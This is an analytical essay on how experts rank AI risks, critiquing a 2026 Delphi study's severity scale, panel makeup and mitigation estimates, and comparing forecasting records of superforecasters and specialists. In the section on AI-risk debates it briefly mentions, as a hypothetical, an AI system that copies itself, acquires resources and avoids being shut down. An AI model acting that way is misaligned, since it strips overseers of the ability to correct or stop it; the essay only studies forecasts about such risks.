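Saeri and colleagues chose 10 per cent as a convenient threshold for comparing the risks, so a risk at 9 per cent is not meaningfully safer than one at 11 per cent. They warn that small changes to the severity scale could move some risks across the threshold.

The panellists also did not estimate the overall chance of catastrophe, and their 18 probabilities are compatible with a very wide range of values. If each risk had a 10 per cent chance and all were independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 per cent. But the risks share causes, and one event could count under several of them. If the catastrophes always happened together, the overall probability would be no higher than that of the most likely one, 21.5 per cent.

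### How much difference mitigations would make

With pragmatic mitigations, mean severity fell for every risk, by 0.36 to 0.53 points. Experts still gave five risks more than a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm: dangerous capabilities (12 per cent), weapons and cyberattacks (12 per cent), environmental harm (12 per cent), power centralisation (11 per cent), and inequality and unemployment (11 per cent). All 24 risks stayed at 5 per cent or more.

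The direction of the change is unsurprising, since the same people rated both scenarios and the second was by definition an improvement. The size of the change is more informative, but it may partly reflect a habit of choosing round numbers. One panellist, who had lowered their estimate by about five percentage points, wondered how much bias that choice involved.

The probability of catastrophe fell most for some of the risks that started high. It fell by about 10 percentage points for competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities, by 9 for weapons and cyberattacks, and by 8 for misalignment, which ended at 9 per cent. Saeri and colleagues suggest as possible explanations that panellists thought these risks easier to reduce, that they believed work on them had already begun, or that the probabilities simply had further to fall. The last explanation does not fully account for competitive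 dynamics, which began about four points below weapons and cyberattacks yet fell slightly further. One panellist thought developers could calm the race fairly easily, for example by forming a mutual insurance company whose members would police one another, but was less sure about races between countries.

By contrast, panellists thought that cheap measures would do less to reduce power centralisation and inequality, because the companies that build AI are often best placed to profit from it. The estimate for environmental harm stayed high because data centres would keep using energy, but it came from the study's smallest group of raters.

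### Who would suffer, and who should act

The survey also asked panellists to rate seven types of actor on two five-point scales, one for vulnerability and one for responsibility. Vulnerability meant how exposed an actor was to a risk and how much the risk would hurt it. Responsibility combined an actor's duty to deal with the risk, its ability to do so, and its part in causing the harm.

Panellists thought AI users and "affected stakeholders" were the most vulnerable. The second group includes people AI systems make decisions about, such as job applicants and bank customers, even if they never use the systems. Both groups had median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. AI developers usually got 3 or 4, because they might face lawsuits, new rules and damage to their reputations. Companies that supply computing power and data were rated the least vulnerable, with a median of 2 for most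 risks.

The order was very different for responsibility. Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, received median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies for most risks. Affected stakeholders mostly received 2 or 3. One panellist compared developers with social media platforms, arguing that individuals who share falsehoods are partly to blame but the platform is a better place to intervene.

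This gap exists in other industries too. Airline passengers suffer when a plane crashes, but manufacturers and regulators are responsible for preventing crashes. Saeri and colleagues argue that aviation has binding standards and liability rules that make the responsible parties act, while AI has few. A developer that spends more time on safety uses its own resources and may fall behind competitors, while other people get most of the benefit.

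That argument is plausible, but it is the team's own. On its MIT project page, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team writes that "experts point to" the need for stronger controls, enforceable rules and international coordination. Some panellists called for such measures in their comments, but the survey did not ask the panel to choose between policies or judge which measures would work.

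#### Where the panel agreed

For vulnerability and responsibility, the team defined consensus as at least 90 per cent of ratings falling within one point of the median, with a minimum share matching it exactly. That share is more than 60 per cent in the methods section but more than 50 per cent in the supplement. Suppose 100 people rate an actor, and 92 of them are within one point of the median, including 55 who match it exactly. They have reached a consensus under the supplement's rule but not under the one in the methods section. The chart captions mention only the 90 per cent requirement, so it is not clear which version produced the published results.

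Whichever version of the consensus rule the team used, panellists agreed most about extreme cases. They reached consensus 81 per cent of the time when the median rating for an actor's vulnerability was 5, compared with 14 per cent when it was 3. How striking this difference is depends on the rule. If the median is 5, the top of the scale, more than half of the ratings must be 5, so the supplement's requirement is always met. If the median is 3, ratings can easily be split between 2, 3 and 4 and fail to meet it. But if the team applied only the 90 per cent requirement, consensus was harder to reach at the top, because only two ratings (4 and 5) are within a point of 5, while three are within a point of 3.

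Saeri and colleagues regard disagreements about vulnerability as largely factual and those about responsibility as largely moral, but the panellists' comments suggest that some disagreements were about what words mean. On attacks against AI systems, one panellist gave users a low rating because attackers target developers and the companies that deploy AI, even though users often suffer in the end. Another objected to calling governments vulnerable to governance failure, since governments are the ones that fail. Clearer wording of the question might settle these two points, though better evidence would not.

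Comments about responsibility show similar confusion about what the question meant, alongside real moral disagreement about who deserves blame. As an example of the confusion, one panellist gave regulators a low rating for fraud because their job is to hold others responsible, just as a judge is not responsible for the crimes that come to court. On the moral question, another thought users should bear more responsibility for discrimination than developers, and compared general-purpose AI to a knife, which a manufacturer cannot make safe without making it useless.

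### Which sectors are most exposed

Panellists also rated how vulnerable 14 sectors of the economy are to AI risks. They rated information, national security and finance as the most vulnerable. The information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting and telecommunications, seemed especially exposed to disinformation and loss of privacy. National security was most exposed to dangerous capabilities and to weapons and cyberattacks, and finance to fraud and to failures or security weaknesses in AI systems. Health care had a median rating of 4 for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance on AI.

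Hotels and restaurants, farming and manufacturing, and the arts had lower ratings, usually 2 or 3. The team merged some sectors to keep the survey short, which may hide differences between them. One panellist rated the category containing hotels and restaurants higher because it also includes charities and religious organisations, and cited a 2022 cyberattack on the International Committee of the Red Cross that exposed the data of more than 515,000 vulnerable people. The team also chose panellists for their knowledge of AI risk, not of particular industries, so the sector ratings are probably more useful for deciding what to investigate than for measuring how exposed a given hospital or bank is.

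### What worried the panel as a whole

In a separate question, panellists saw all 24 risks, including those outside their own areas, and picked up to three that most concerned them over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, picked by 26.8 per cent, followed by power centralisation (23.5 per cent) and disinformation and influence (22.1 per cent). Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality were each picked by 21.6 per cent. These percentages are consistent with 213 respondents rather than 272, and about that many finished all three rounds.

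No single risk dominated the panel's choices. If everyone had picked three risks at random, 12.5 per cent of respondents would have chosen each one. About twice that share chose weapons and cyberattacks, but nearly three-quarters of respondents left that risk out.

Weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation and dangerous capabilities were in the top five for both concern and severity. Competitive dynamics and false information were in the top five only for severity. The rankings differed more for overreliance on AI and its unsafe use, which came eighth for concern but 20th for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may worry more about prominent risks outside their own field, or care about things that the severity scale misses. The scale could be missing some effects of overreliance, since a gradual loss of judgement or of close relationships doesn't clearly fit any of the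 ten kinds of harm.

Panellists also used different standards for choosing their top concerns. One weighed each risk's likelihood against its potential damage. Another chose harms that would be hard to reverse and left out probable ones, such as privacy breaches, that they expected governments and companies to bring under control. A third chose the loss of human agency partly because they expected others to neglect it.

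## Whose concerns does an expert ranking represent?

People exposed to different harms want different risks put first. A call-centre worker may worry most about losing her job to a chatbot, while a biosecurity official worries about engineered pathogens. If a government follows an expert panel's ranking when it spends money, people whose main concern ranks low may get little help. They may also find it harder to complain, since officials can answer that experts have already considered the matter.

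Such unfairness can come from who answers the questions or from how the survey weighs one harm against another, and fixing one doesn't fix the other. A panel that mirrored the world's population would still produce a skewed ranking if its scale gave some harms almost no weight. Even with a perfect scale, panellists who all led similar lives might overlook harms they never see.

### Who was asked

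Saeri and colleagues recruited panellists in 37 countries, but 79 per cent of the 211 who gave a region came from North America (91) or Europe (76), which together have about one in seven of the world's people. Asia, where more than half of the world's people live, had 17 panellists, Latin America and the Caribbean had three, and Africa had two. Men made up 68 per cent of those who gave their gender. Of the 227 who named a type of employer, 156 worked at universities or other research organisations, 12 in government and nine at the companies that build the most advanced AI.

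Where panellists live may affect what they notice. One panellist who rated toxic content thought AI companies moderate some languages less well than others, and that coordinated campaigns could do severe local damage where institutions are weak. People who live in such places probably know the most about this danger, but few were on the panel. Saeri and colleagues do not report severity ratings by panellists' region, employer or gender, so readers cannot tell how much a different mix of experts would have changed the ranking.

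The panel rated AI users and "affected stakeholders" as the most vulnerable groups, and one panellist wrote that the latter "bear the impact at population scale". But people from these groups could take part only if they also qualified as experts. The study therefore records only experts' views on the public's exposure to AI.

Experts in other subjects might not have used the same list of risks. In *AI Risks* (2026), a column for the Clark Center Forum, which polls economists, Duncan Weldon mentions the fear of human extinction and then discusses overpriced shares. The largest cloud-computing companies look set to invest about $800 billion this year, and Weldon worries that a boom of this size endangers the whole economy. None of the 24 categories in the 2026 Delphi study clearly covers a crash after overinvestment in AI, though such a crash could easily cost more than $100 billion.

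### Where experts and the public differ

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2025, reports 2024 surveys of 5,410 US adults and about 1,000 AI experts. Of the public, 51 per cent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 15 per cent of the experts. Among the experts, 76 per cent thought AI was more likely to benefit than harm them personally, compared with 24 per cent of the public.

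The gap was much wider on some subjects than on others:

| Extremely or very concerned about | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI eliminating jobs | 56% | 25% |
| Loss of human connection | 57% | 37% |
| People getting inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Bias | 55% | 55% |

Experts may worry less about jobs because they know more about what AI can do, or because they expect to keep their own. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

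The experts in this survey, found largely through AI conferences, also differed from the Delphi panellists, who worked on AI's risks. The Delphi panel did take job losses seriously, and kept inequality and unemployment among the five most likely causes of catastrophe even with pragmatic mitigations. It gave less weight to the public's worry about human connection, ranking the closest category, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use, near the bottom for severity.

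These figures do not show whether the public would agree with the Delphi panel's top five. The Pew Research Center survey covered only the United States, its list of specific concerns did not include weapons or cyberattacks, and AI has advanced a great deal since 2024.

### How the severity scale weighs lives against money

Any panel would have had to use the study's severity scale, which contains its own value judgements. The catastrophic threshold implies $100,000 per death, but the implied rate differs elsewhere on the scale. The severe level begins at about 100 casualties or $100 million, which is $1 million per casualty, and ends at 1 million deaths or $10 billion, which is $10,000 per death.

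Governments use much higher figures when they decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. Economists call such a figure the value of a statistical life and derive it largely from what people will pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in risk. If each of 100,000 people would pay $132 to lower their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $13.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation set this figure for 2023. British departments use roughly £2 million, or about $2.5 million.

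At the American figure of about $13 million per death, $100 billion is equivalent to about 7,600 deaths, but the Delphi scale puts it level with 1 million. A disaster that killed 100,000 people would be a loss of $1.3 trillion, yet the scale puts it one level below a purely financial loss of $100 billion. Taken literally, the scale therefore overweights financial losses relative to deaths, though panellists may not have read it that way.

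The value of a life can also reverse a ranking. Suppose risk X will cost 1,000 lives and $1 billion, and risk Y will cost 100 lives and $10 billion. If a life is worth v dollars, the total harm from X is 1,000v + $1 billion, and the total harm from Y is 100v + $10 billion. The two are equal when 900v = $9 billion, so the order flips at $10 million a life:

| Value of a life | Harm from X | Harm from Y | Worse risk |
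|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 (implied by the catastrophic threshold) | $1.1 billion | $10.0 billion | Y |
| $2.5 million (roughly British) | $3.5 billion | $10.3 billion | Y |
| $10 million | $11.0 billion | $11.0 billion | Equal |
| $13.2 million (US Department of Transportation) | $14.2 billion | $11.3 billion | X |

An American and a British official could agree on every fact about X and Y and still rank them in opposite orders. A Delphi panellist would have had to give X and Y the same rating, because both death tolls and both financial losses fall within the severe level.

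Official values for preventing a death do not settle how a worldwide ranking should weigh deaths in different countries. They depend on what people can afford to pay, so they tend to be lower in poorer countries. Using local values would count a death in Malawi for much less than a death in Switzerland, which many people would find abhorrent.

Harms without a price are even harder to place on a scale. Permanent authoritarian rule shares the catastrophic level with 1 million deaths, and Saeri and colleagues concede that it might be closer to 100 million. They suggest a separate Delphi study to agree on a better scale. Experts could make the scale more consistent, but their expertise doesn't qualify them to decide how many deaths are as bad as the end of democracy.

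A total can also hide who is harmed. One panellist gave the example of a formula for estimating kidney function. Some versions overestimate it in certain groups, so fewer of those patients get transplants and more die waiting. These deaths would get the same physical-harm rating if they were spread evenly across the population. The scale also has a column for unequal treatment, but panellists had to decide for themselves how to combine the two ratings.

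### Harms the scale leaves out

The scale counts some damage to nature and rates the extinction of a species as severe, but it has no entry for the suffering of individual animals. If AI helped farmers keep chickens in more crowded sheds, the scale would not count the birds' suffering, but it would rate a $2 million loss to a rival farm as substantial.

The team told panellists to rate the risk concerning the welfare of AI systems using the column on human and civil rights, adapting it "where appropriate". Several panellists wrote that their ratings reflected confusion about the question more than a view of the risk's importance. When rating who was responsible, panellists disagreed about whether the harm was to AI systems or to people.

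Both omissions arose because the team built its scale around people and institutions. To include animals or AI systems, the team would have had to take a position on disputed moral questions, such as how much suffering in chickens is as bad as one human death, or whether an AI system can suffer at all. Leaving them out also takes a position, because it gives harm to them a weight of zero. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their study probably undercounts risks to animals. A more representative human panel might not correct this, since people everywhere may neglect animals and AI systems.

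### What happened when regulators ranked environmental risks

Environmental regulators faced these problems decades ago. In 1986 and 1987, about 75 senior managers and staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compared 31 problems for the report *Unfinished Business* (1987), considering four types of risk separately: cancer, other harm to health, ecological damage, and harm to "welfare", such as damage to buildings and statues. No government agency had produced such a report before, and the EPA was nervous about it. Davies, in *Comparing Environmental Risks*, describes a meeting at which someone suggested giving it to Congress in a plain brown wrapper, with no sign of who wrote it.

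EPA staff found that the agency's priorities were closer to public opinion than to their own risk estimates. They rated indoor air pollution and global warming as relatively high risks and hazardous waste sites as relatively low, while opinion polls showed the reverse, according to *Comparative Risk*, an encyclopedia article.

*Perception of Risk* (1987), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, suggests that experts and the public rank hazards differently partly because they disagree about what should count as risk. In one study it describes, members of the League of Women Voters and a group of students each ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. The lay groups estimated that nuclear power killed very few people in an ordinary year, but they also cared about whether a hazard was dreaded, unfamiliar or involuntary, and whether it could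 kill a great many people at once. The experts' rankings mostly followed annual deaths.

Experts often judge risks by death counts while laypeople fear catastrophe, but with AI these roles are partly reversed. Many risk specialists now stress rare disasters without precedent, while much of the public worries about jobs and human contact.

The EPA staff's ranking also had flaws. The staff had defined the 31 problems to match the agency's laws and programmes, which left out the loss of habitats and of genetic diversity. They also compared only the risks that remained under existing controls, so a problem could rank low because the EPA was already spending money on it. The EPA's *Report of the Cancer Work Group* (1987) warned against treating its ranking as a list of priorities for regulation, but campaigners later used *Unfinished Business* to argue that every environmental protection should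 have to pass a cost-benefit test.

In 1989 the EPA's new head, William Reilly, asked the agency's Science Advisory Board to review the report and, as far as possible, to merge its separate rankings. The board set up a committee of 39 people from universities, state government, industry and campaign groups, including employees of General Motors and the Environmental Defense Fund. The board's *Reducing Risk* (1990) contains no single ranking. One subcommittee sorted ecological problems into high, medium and low risk. Another named four health problems for which the evidence of high risk was firmest, without putting them in order.

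The committee gave missing data as one reason, but it also recognised that no amount of data could settle whether a risk to old people is worse than a risk to infants. It wrote that subjective values "always will — and should — influence" such rankings. It still thought the EPA should spend its money where it could reduce risk the most, but told the agency to listen to the public too, because public views of risk include concerns about justice and equity that scientific estimates leave out.

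The committee's treatment of nature is relevant to the entries missing from the Delphi scale. Economists often valued natural resources by asking what people would pay to keep them. The committee objected that few people would pay anything for plankton or fungi, although valuable ecosystems depend on them. It also held that ecosystems have moral value apart from their use to people, and urged the EPA to treat ecological risk as seriously as risk to human health.

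In *Understanding Risk* (1996), a committee of the US National Research Council argued that even describing a risk involves value judgements, and that affected citizens often have "essential information" that specialists lack. It wanted citizens to take part from the start, in defining the problem and choosing which outcomes to study, because mistrust can begin at that stage. In the Delphi study, researchers made the equivalent decisions when they chose the 24 categories and the ten kinds of harm, before the first panellist answered.

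### What the remedies have achieved

One remedy is a quota for each region, gender or type of employer. A quota would probably add knowledge that a narrower panel lacks, but it may not bring experts' views much closer to the public's. In the Pew Research Center survey, 24 per cent of female experts were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 11 per cent of male experts. With equal numbers of men and women, the share of all experts would have been about 17.5 per cent instead of 15, still far below the public's 51 per cent.

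Saeri and colleagues suggest that future studies could reweight their samples so that answers from under-represented groups count for more. This works badly when a sample includes very few people from a group. Nearly a fifth of the world's people live in Africa, so the answers of the two African panellists would each have to be counted about 20 times, and the result would depend heavily on which two people happened to answer.

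Reporting results by subgroup can reveal differences that an average hides. Among the experts whom Pew Research Center surveyed, 60 per cent of those at universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those at private companies. But the survey included too few Black or Hispanic experts to report their views separately. The Delphi panel would have the same problem with its African members. The average panellist rated about a third of the risks, so African panellists would give, on average, fewer than one rating per risk. The panel's 71 women would give about 25 ratings per risk, enough for a rough comparison with men.

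#### Citizens who study the evidence

From 1989 to 1991, Vermont ran a project to rank environmental problems, in which state employees studied the problems and a committee of 20 citizens made the main decisions. Minard writes in *A focus on risk* that the employees appealed when the committee changed their list of problems. The committee members held public forums, attended training sessions and spent a weekend questioning the employees about their findings. Then, with an outside facilitator, they ranked the problems separately for health, ecosystems and quality of life, and finally in one combined list.

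After a year of study, the committee disagreed with the wider public. An informal survey had found that Vermonters worried most about contaminated drinking water and least about indoor air pollution and radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. The committee ranked indoor air pollution and radon among the highest risks and drinking water somewhere in the middle. This suggests that some of the disagreement between experts and the public disappears when people have time to learn. It also raises the question of whether the committee still represented the public, because 20 people who have spent a year studying risk no longer think like their neighbours. They still share their neighbours' interests, though, and that may matter more than sharing their views.

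Minard, who directed the project and so was not a detached judge, thought the committee gave the ranking more credibility than a study by officials alone would have had. But the project lacked the publicity that a governor could have brought, and its organisers left a new administration to plan the second phase, on how to reduce the risks. Minard thought this weakened the project's ability to bring political change.

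Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a more standardised way for groups to rank risks. Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, point out that earlier projects had described risks inconsistently and that nobody had tested whether their rankings were valid or repeatable. In their method, participants read a short description of each risk in a common format, covering features such as expected deaths and how well scientists understand the danger. They rank the risks directly and also state how much each feature matters to them, which a formula turns into a second ranking. If the two rankings differ, participants can reconsider. They then discuss the risks in small groups and try to agree on an order.

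Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, tested a group ranking method on 218 risk managers, who ranked risks to pupils at a fictional school. The participants' direct rankings were fairly consistent with those calculated from the weights they gave to different features of the risks, and most participants were satisfied with their group's result. Different groups reached similar rankings even when they disagreed about which features mattered most. If that held for AI, some disputes over values would not affect the ranking. But consistency and agreement were both lower for a set of high-variance risks, and many AI risks have an unusually wide range of possible outcomes.

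Later studies tested the method with ordinary citizens. In *Evaluating an analytic-deliberative method for ranking environmental risks* (2010), five groups of eight or nine Chinese participants ranked ten local hazards. According to *Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* (2019), people who used the method to rank threats to US homeland security produced better-informed rankings, with less sign of bias, than respondents to a nationally representative survey. This is good evidence that deliberation improves on a quick poll, but weaker evidence on whether people who did not take part would regard the result as fair.

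Deliberation is also expensive. A citizens' panel on all 24 AI risks would need a lot of preparation, and its conclusions might soon be out of date. The National Academies committee admitted that many of its examples of public participation had never been carefully evaluated.

#### Several rankings side by side

Organisers can also publish several rankings and let readers apply their own values. In 1987 the EPA's staff published a separate ranking for each of their four types of risk, and the Vermont committee published three separate lists alongside its combined one. Someone who cared mainly about wildlife could see which problems threatened it, whatever the committee thought about health.

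Readers cannot reweight the severity ratings from the 2026 Delphi study by kind of harm, because panellists gave one probability distribution for each risk and scenario, covering all ten kinds together. A reader who values a life at $10 million, for example, cannot recalculate the ranking, because the data do not separate expected deaths from expected financial losses. Future studies could ask about each kind of harm separately, but this would take panellists longer. A panellist who rates eight risks under two scenarios gives 16 distributions. Separate answers for all ten kinds of harm would require 160. Asking only about deaths, money and political rights would require 48, which might be manageable if panellists rated fewer risks.

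### Which questions are for experts

A defender of expert panels can reply that most of this criticism is irrelevant. How likely AI is to help someone release a pathogen by 2030 is a factual question, and the answer does not depend on where the respondent lives. Estimating it does not require a representative sample of the population, any more than forecasting a hurricane does, and adding people who know nothing about biology would make the estimate worse.

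This is right about probabilities, with two qualifications. First, some of the relevant facts are local. A nurse may know that her colleagues have stopped checking an AI system's advice, while a biologist who studies pathogens probably does not. Second, the estimates themselves involve value judgements. Minard notes that the EPA's way of estimating cancer risk deliberately erred towards overstating the danger when data were uncertain, which may be wise but depends on a judgement about which mistake is worse.

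The reply is much weaker for the Delphi panellists' other tasks, which were to weigh deaths against money and lost rights, pick the risks that concerned them most and say who should be responsible. In a fairer procedure, experts would estimate the deaths, losses and other harms from each risk, and a well-informed group of citizens would decide how much each harm matters. In the example above, experts would supply the figures of 1,000 lives and $1 billion for risk X, and the citizens would set the value of a life.

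Citizens could start with the question of responsibility, which requires no new probability estimates. Saeri and colleagues regard disagreement about responsibility as largely moral, yet they asked only experts about it.

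## How accurate are experts' probabilities of AI harm?

Even if citizens decide how much each harm matters, a ranking of risks still depends on the experts' probabilities, and nobody knows how accurate those are for AI catastrophes. AI specialists and people with excellent forecasting records have given estimates that differ by a factor of about six in one comparison and more than 150 in another, so at least one group must be very inaccurate.

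### How researchers score forecasts

To check a forecaster's calibration, a researcher takes all the events the forecaster gave a probability of about 10 per cent and counts how many happened. About one in ten should have. But calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. In a city where it rains on 30 per cent of days, someone who forecasts a 30 per cent chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. The Brier score, which squares the forecast's error, rewards forecasters both for calibration and for telling wet days from dry ones.

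In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, asked superforecasters and specialists whether an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters put the chance at 2.3 per cent and the specialists at 8.6 per cent. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard. The outcome therefore counts as 1, and the Brier scores are:

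Superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95

Specialists: (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84

A perfect score is 0, and anyone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Both groups did badly on this question, but one question is weak evidence about their accuracy, because events with a 2.3 per cent chance sometimes happen.

Forecasts of rare harms are much harder to score. Suppose Ana gives an AI catastrophe by 2030 a 1 per cent chance, Ben gives it 10 per cent, and 2030 passes without one. Ana gave this outcome a 99 per cent chance and Ben gave it 90 per cent, so it favours her by only 1.1 to 1. Someone who had trusted them equally should now lean towards Ana by 52 to 48. Favouring her by 20 to 1 would take 32 independent questions like this, all ending without a catastrophe.

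The 2026 Delphi study covers only 24 risks, and they are not independent. If its figures were calibrated, the 18 risks given at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe by September 2030 should produce about two catastrophes on average (18 × 0.1 = 1.8), counting an event once for each risk it falls under. If none occurred, that would be only weak evidence against the panel's estimates, because risks with shared causes may produce several catastrophes together or none at all.

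Forecasts of harm are also hard to check because people may disagree about what happened. Officials can count deaths, at least roughly, but people could argue for years about whether the world had suffered a "global loss of privacy", one of the study's descriptions of catastrophe, and whether AI had caused it. Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey whose questions came due within a year. But someone who accurately predicts how fast AI improves may still misjudge how much harm it does.

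### Specialists and superforecasters

The Olympiad question came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues ran from June to October 2022. They recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in AI, biological weapons, nuclear war, climate change or existential risk in general. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams, some of which mixed the two groups. The organisers offered prizes for persuasive explanations as well as for accuracy.

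The median forecasts for AI remained far apart:

| By 2100 | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period | 12% | 2.1% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.4% |

Individual estimates varied even more widely than these medians. The middle 90 per cent of estimates for extinction ran from about one in a million to 37 per cent, excluding seven answers of exactly zero.

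The Institute later scored the tournament's short-range questions and found no significant difference in overall accuracy between superforecasters and specialists. Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters did so by more. On four measures of progress, including the Olympiad, the superforecasters gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7 per cent, compared with 24.6 per cent for the specialists.

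Superforecasters' low estimates of AI catastrophe may rest partly on an expectation of slow progress that has already proved wrong, which weakens the case for preferring their estimates. It doesn't show that the specialists' estimates are right. Participants' accuracy on short-range questions had little relation to how high they put the long-range risk, so we can't use that accuracy to decide which group to believe.

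Forecasters with strong records also disagree. Samotsvety (2024), a group of such forecasters, published six members' probabilities of an AI catastrophe. They ranged from 1 to 40 per cent, and the group's combined figure was 9.7 per cent. One member said their estimate moved between 0.2 and 20 per cent. Another thought there was a 40 per cent chance of superintelligent AI within ten years, a 70 per cent chance of a million deaths from AI if it arrived, and a 20 per cent chance if it did not. Together these give a 40 per cent chance of a million deaths (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2), counting deaths in wars fought with AI.

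#### Arguing it out

In *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), Josh Rosenberg and colleagues tested whether the two sides had failed to understand each other. They brought together 11 people who were worried about AI, all specialists, and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the participants read each other's arguments, debated them, and looked for events by 2030 that would change their minds.

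By the end of the study, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. Neither group had moved much towards the other. One of the best questions for narrowing the gap was whether evaluators would discover, by 2030, an AI system that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5 per cent of the gap on average.

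The two sides were closer about the distant future. The sceptics put the probability of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years at about 30 per cent, and the worried group put it at about 40 per cent. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon AI would become dangerous and whether people would have time to respond. The study provides little evidence of how many experts hold either view, because it had only 22 participants and the researchers chose them because they disagreed. It suggests that a few rounds of anonymous comments, as in a Delphi study, are unlikely to resolve the disagreement.

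The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future* may help explain why these views are so stable. In the survey, 46 per cent expected only a few actors to be able to develop the most advanced AI in 2035, while 54 per cent expected dozens of states and other groups to be able to do so. Few answers fell in between. The Council thinks the split probably reflects two incompatible views of how AI will develop. One group expects progress to keep depending on ever more data and computing power, and the other expects breakthroughs that make advanced models small and cheap. A single piece of news is unlikely to move someone from one view to the other.

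Researchers can at least separate disagreement about whether a development will happen from disagreement about what its effects would be. Two people may disagree about whether AI will soon automate AI research but agree about how dangerous that would be. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI systems, ran a pilot with the Institute in which 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters predicted how several hypothetical developments would affect society.

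The Forecasting Research Institute (2026) and its partners have since surveyed larger groups for a working paper on AI and the economy: 69 economists, 52 specialists from the AI industry and AI policy, 38 people with strong forecasting records and 401 members of the public, all questioned between October 2025 and February 2026. They also checked whether people's answers were consistent with each other and whether reweighting the economists changed the results. Official statistics will eventually show who was right about economic growth. That will be better evidence of accuracy than anyone now has for AI catastrophe, but on a different subject.

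### How wording moves the answers

The best-known estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI come from surveys of AI researchers that the research project AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In the 2023 survey, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median estimate was 5 per cent and their mean was 16.2 per cent. Another group estimated the probability of the same outcome resulting specifically from humans failing to control advanced AI. Their median was higher, at 10 per cent, even though the outcome cannot be more likely to happen in one particular way than to happen in any way at all.

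Some of that difference may arise because people prefer round numbers, and there are few between 5 and 10 per cent. But the surveys contain a larger inconsistency. Researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047. When AI Impacts asked them about the full automation of every occupation, the date moved to 2116. The two questions differ slightly, but not enough to explain a 69-year gap.

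In a survey of the public connected with the persuasion tournament, people gave risk estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds ("1 in …") than in percentages. A drop that large would turn 5 per cent into 1 in 20 million. A commenter on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* argued that each format anchors people, since a percentage sign makes them think of numbers from 1 to 99. The commenter also asked whether experts would show the same effect.

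Delphi panellists also worked in percentages, because they divided 100 points among five levels of harm. Anyone who thought a catastrophe had a 1 in 5,000 chance would have had to enter 0.02 points, which few people would think of doing. The format may affect specialists less than it affects the public, but the team could have tested this by asking a random half of the panel for odds instead.

Readers can also misunderstand experts' estimates. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel in which the Institute questions the same experts repeatedly. One question asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI had most closely followed a scenario of "rapid" progress. The average answer was 23 per cent, which the Institute first reported as the probability of that scenario. It restored the question's own wording after readers objected,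 according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*. An expert who is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects 23 per cent of colleagues to call it rapid, would also answer 23 per cent. Researchers can score predictions of other people's opinions, but these predictions don't tell them how likely the experts think the scenario is.

#### Later surveys of researchers

The AI Impacts figures are now more than three years old. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the largest survey of AI researchers yet. But its answers are not much newer. The University College London team collected them in the summer of 2024, before "reasoning" models arrived, as Tech Brew (2025) points out. Of the 4,260 respondents, 54 per cent thought AI had more benefits than risks and 9 per cent thought the opposite.

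The London team also asked researchers what worried them most about AI and let them answer in their own words. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team concludes that existential threats were not the main worry, but says that the value of the answers was "not in their predictive power". People asked an open question like this often name a likely harm rather than the most severe one, so a researcher who gives extinction a 5 per cent chance might still write "misinformation".

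More recent opinion seems gloomier. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This doesn't show how likely they think a disaster is, since someone could support a pause whether they put the risk of extinction at 2 per cent or 50 per cent.

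### Who chose to answer

People who worry about AI are more likely to fill in a long survey about its dangers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an extreme case, the audience at a public event on AI at Harvard University. Before the event, the audience's median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The organisers had changed the question slightly and AI had advanced since 2023, but they also attribute the difference to self-selection.

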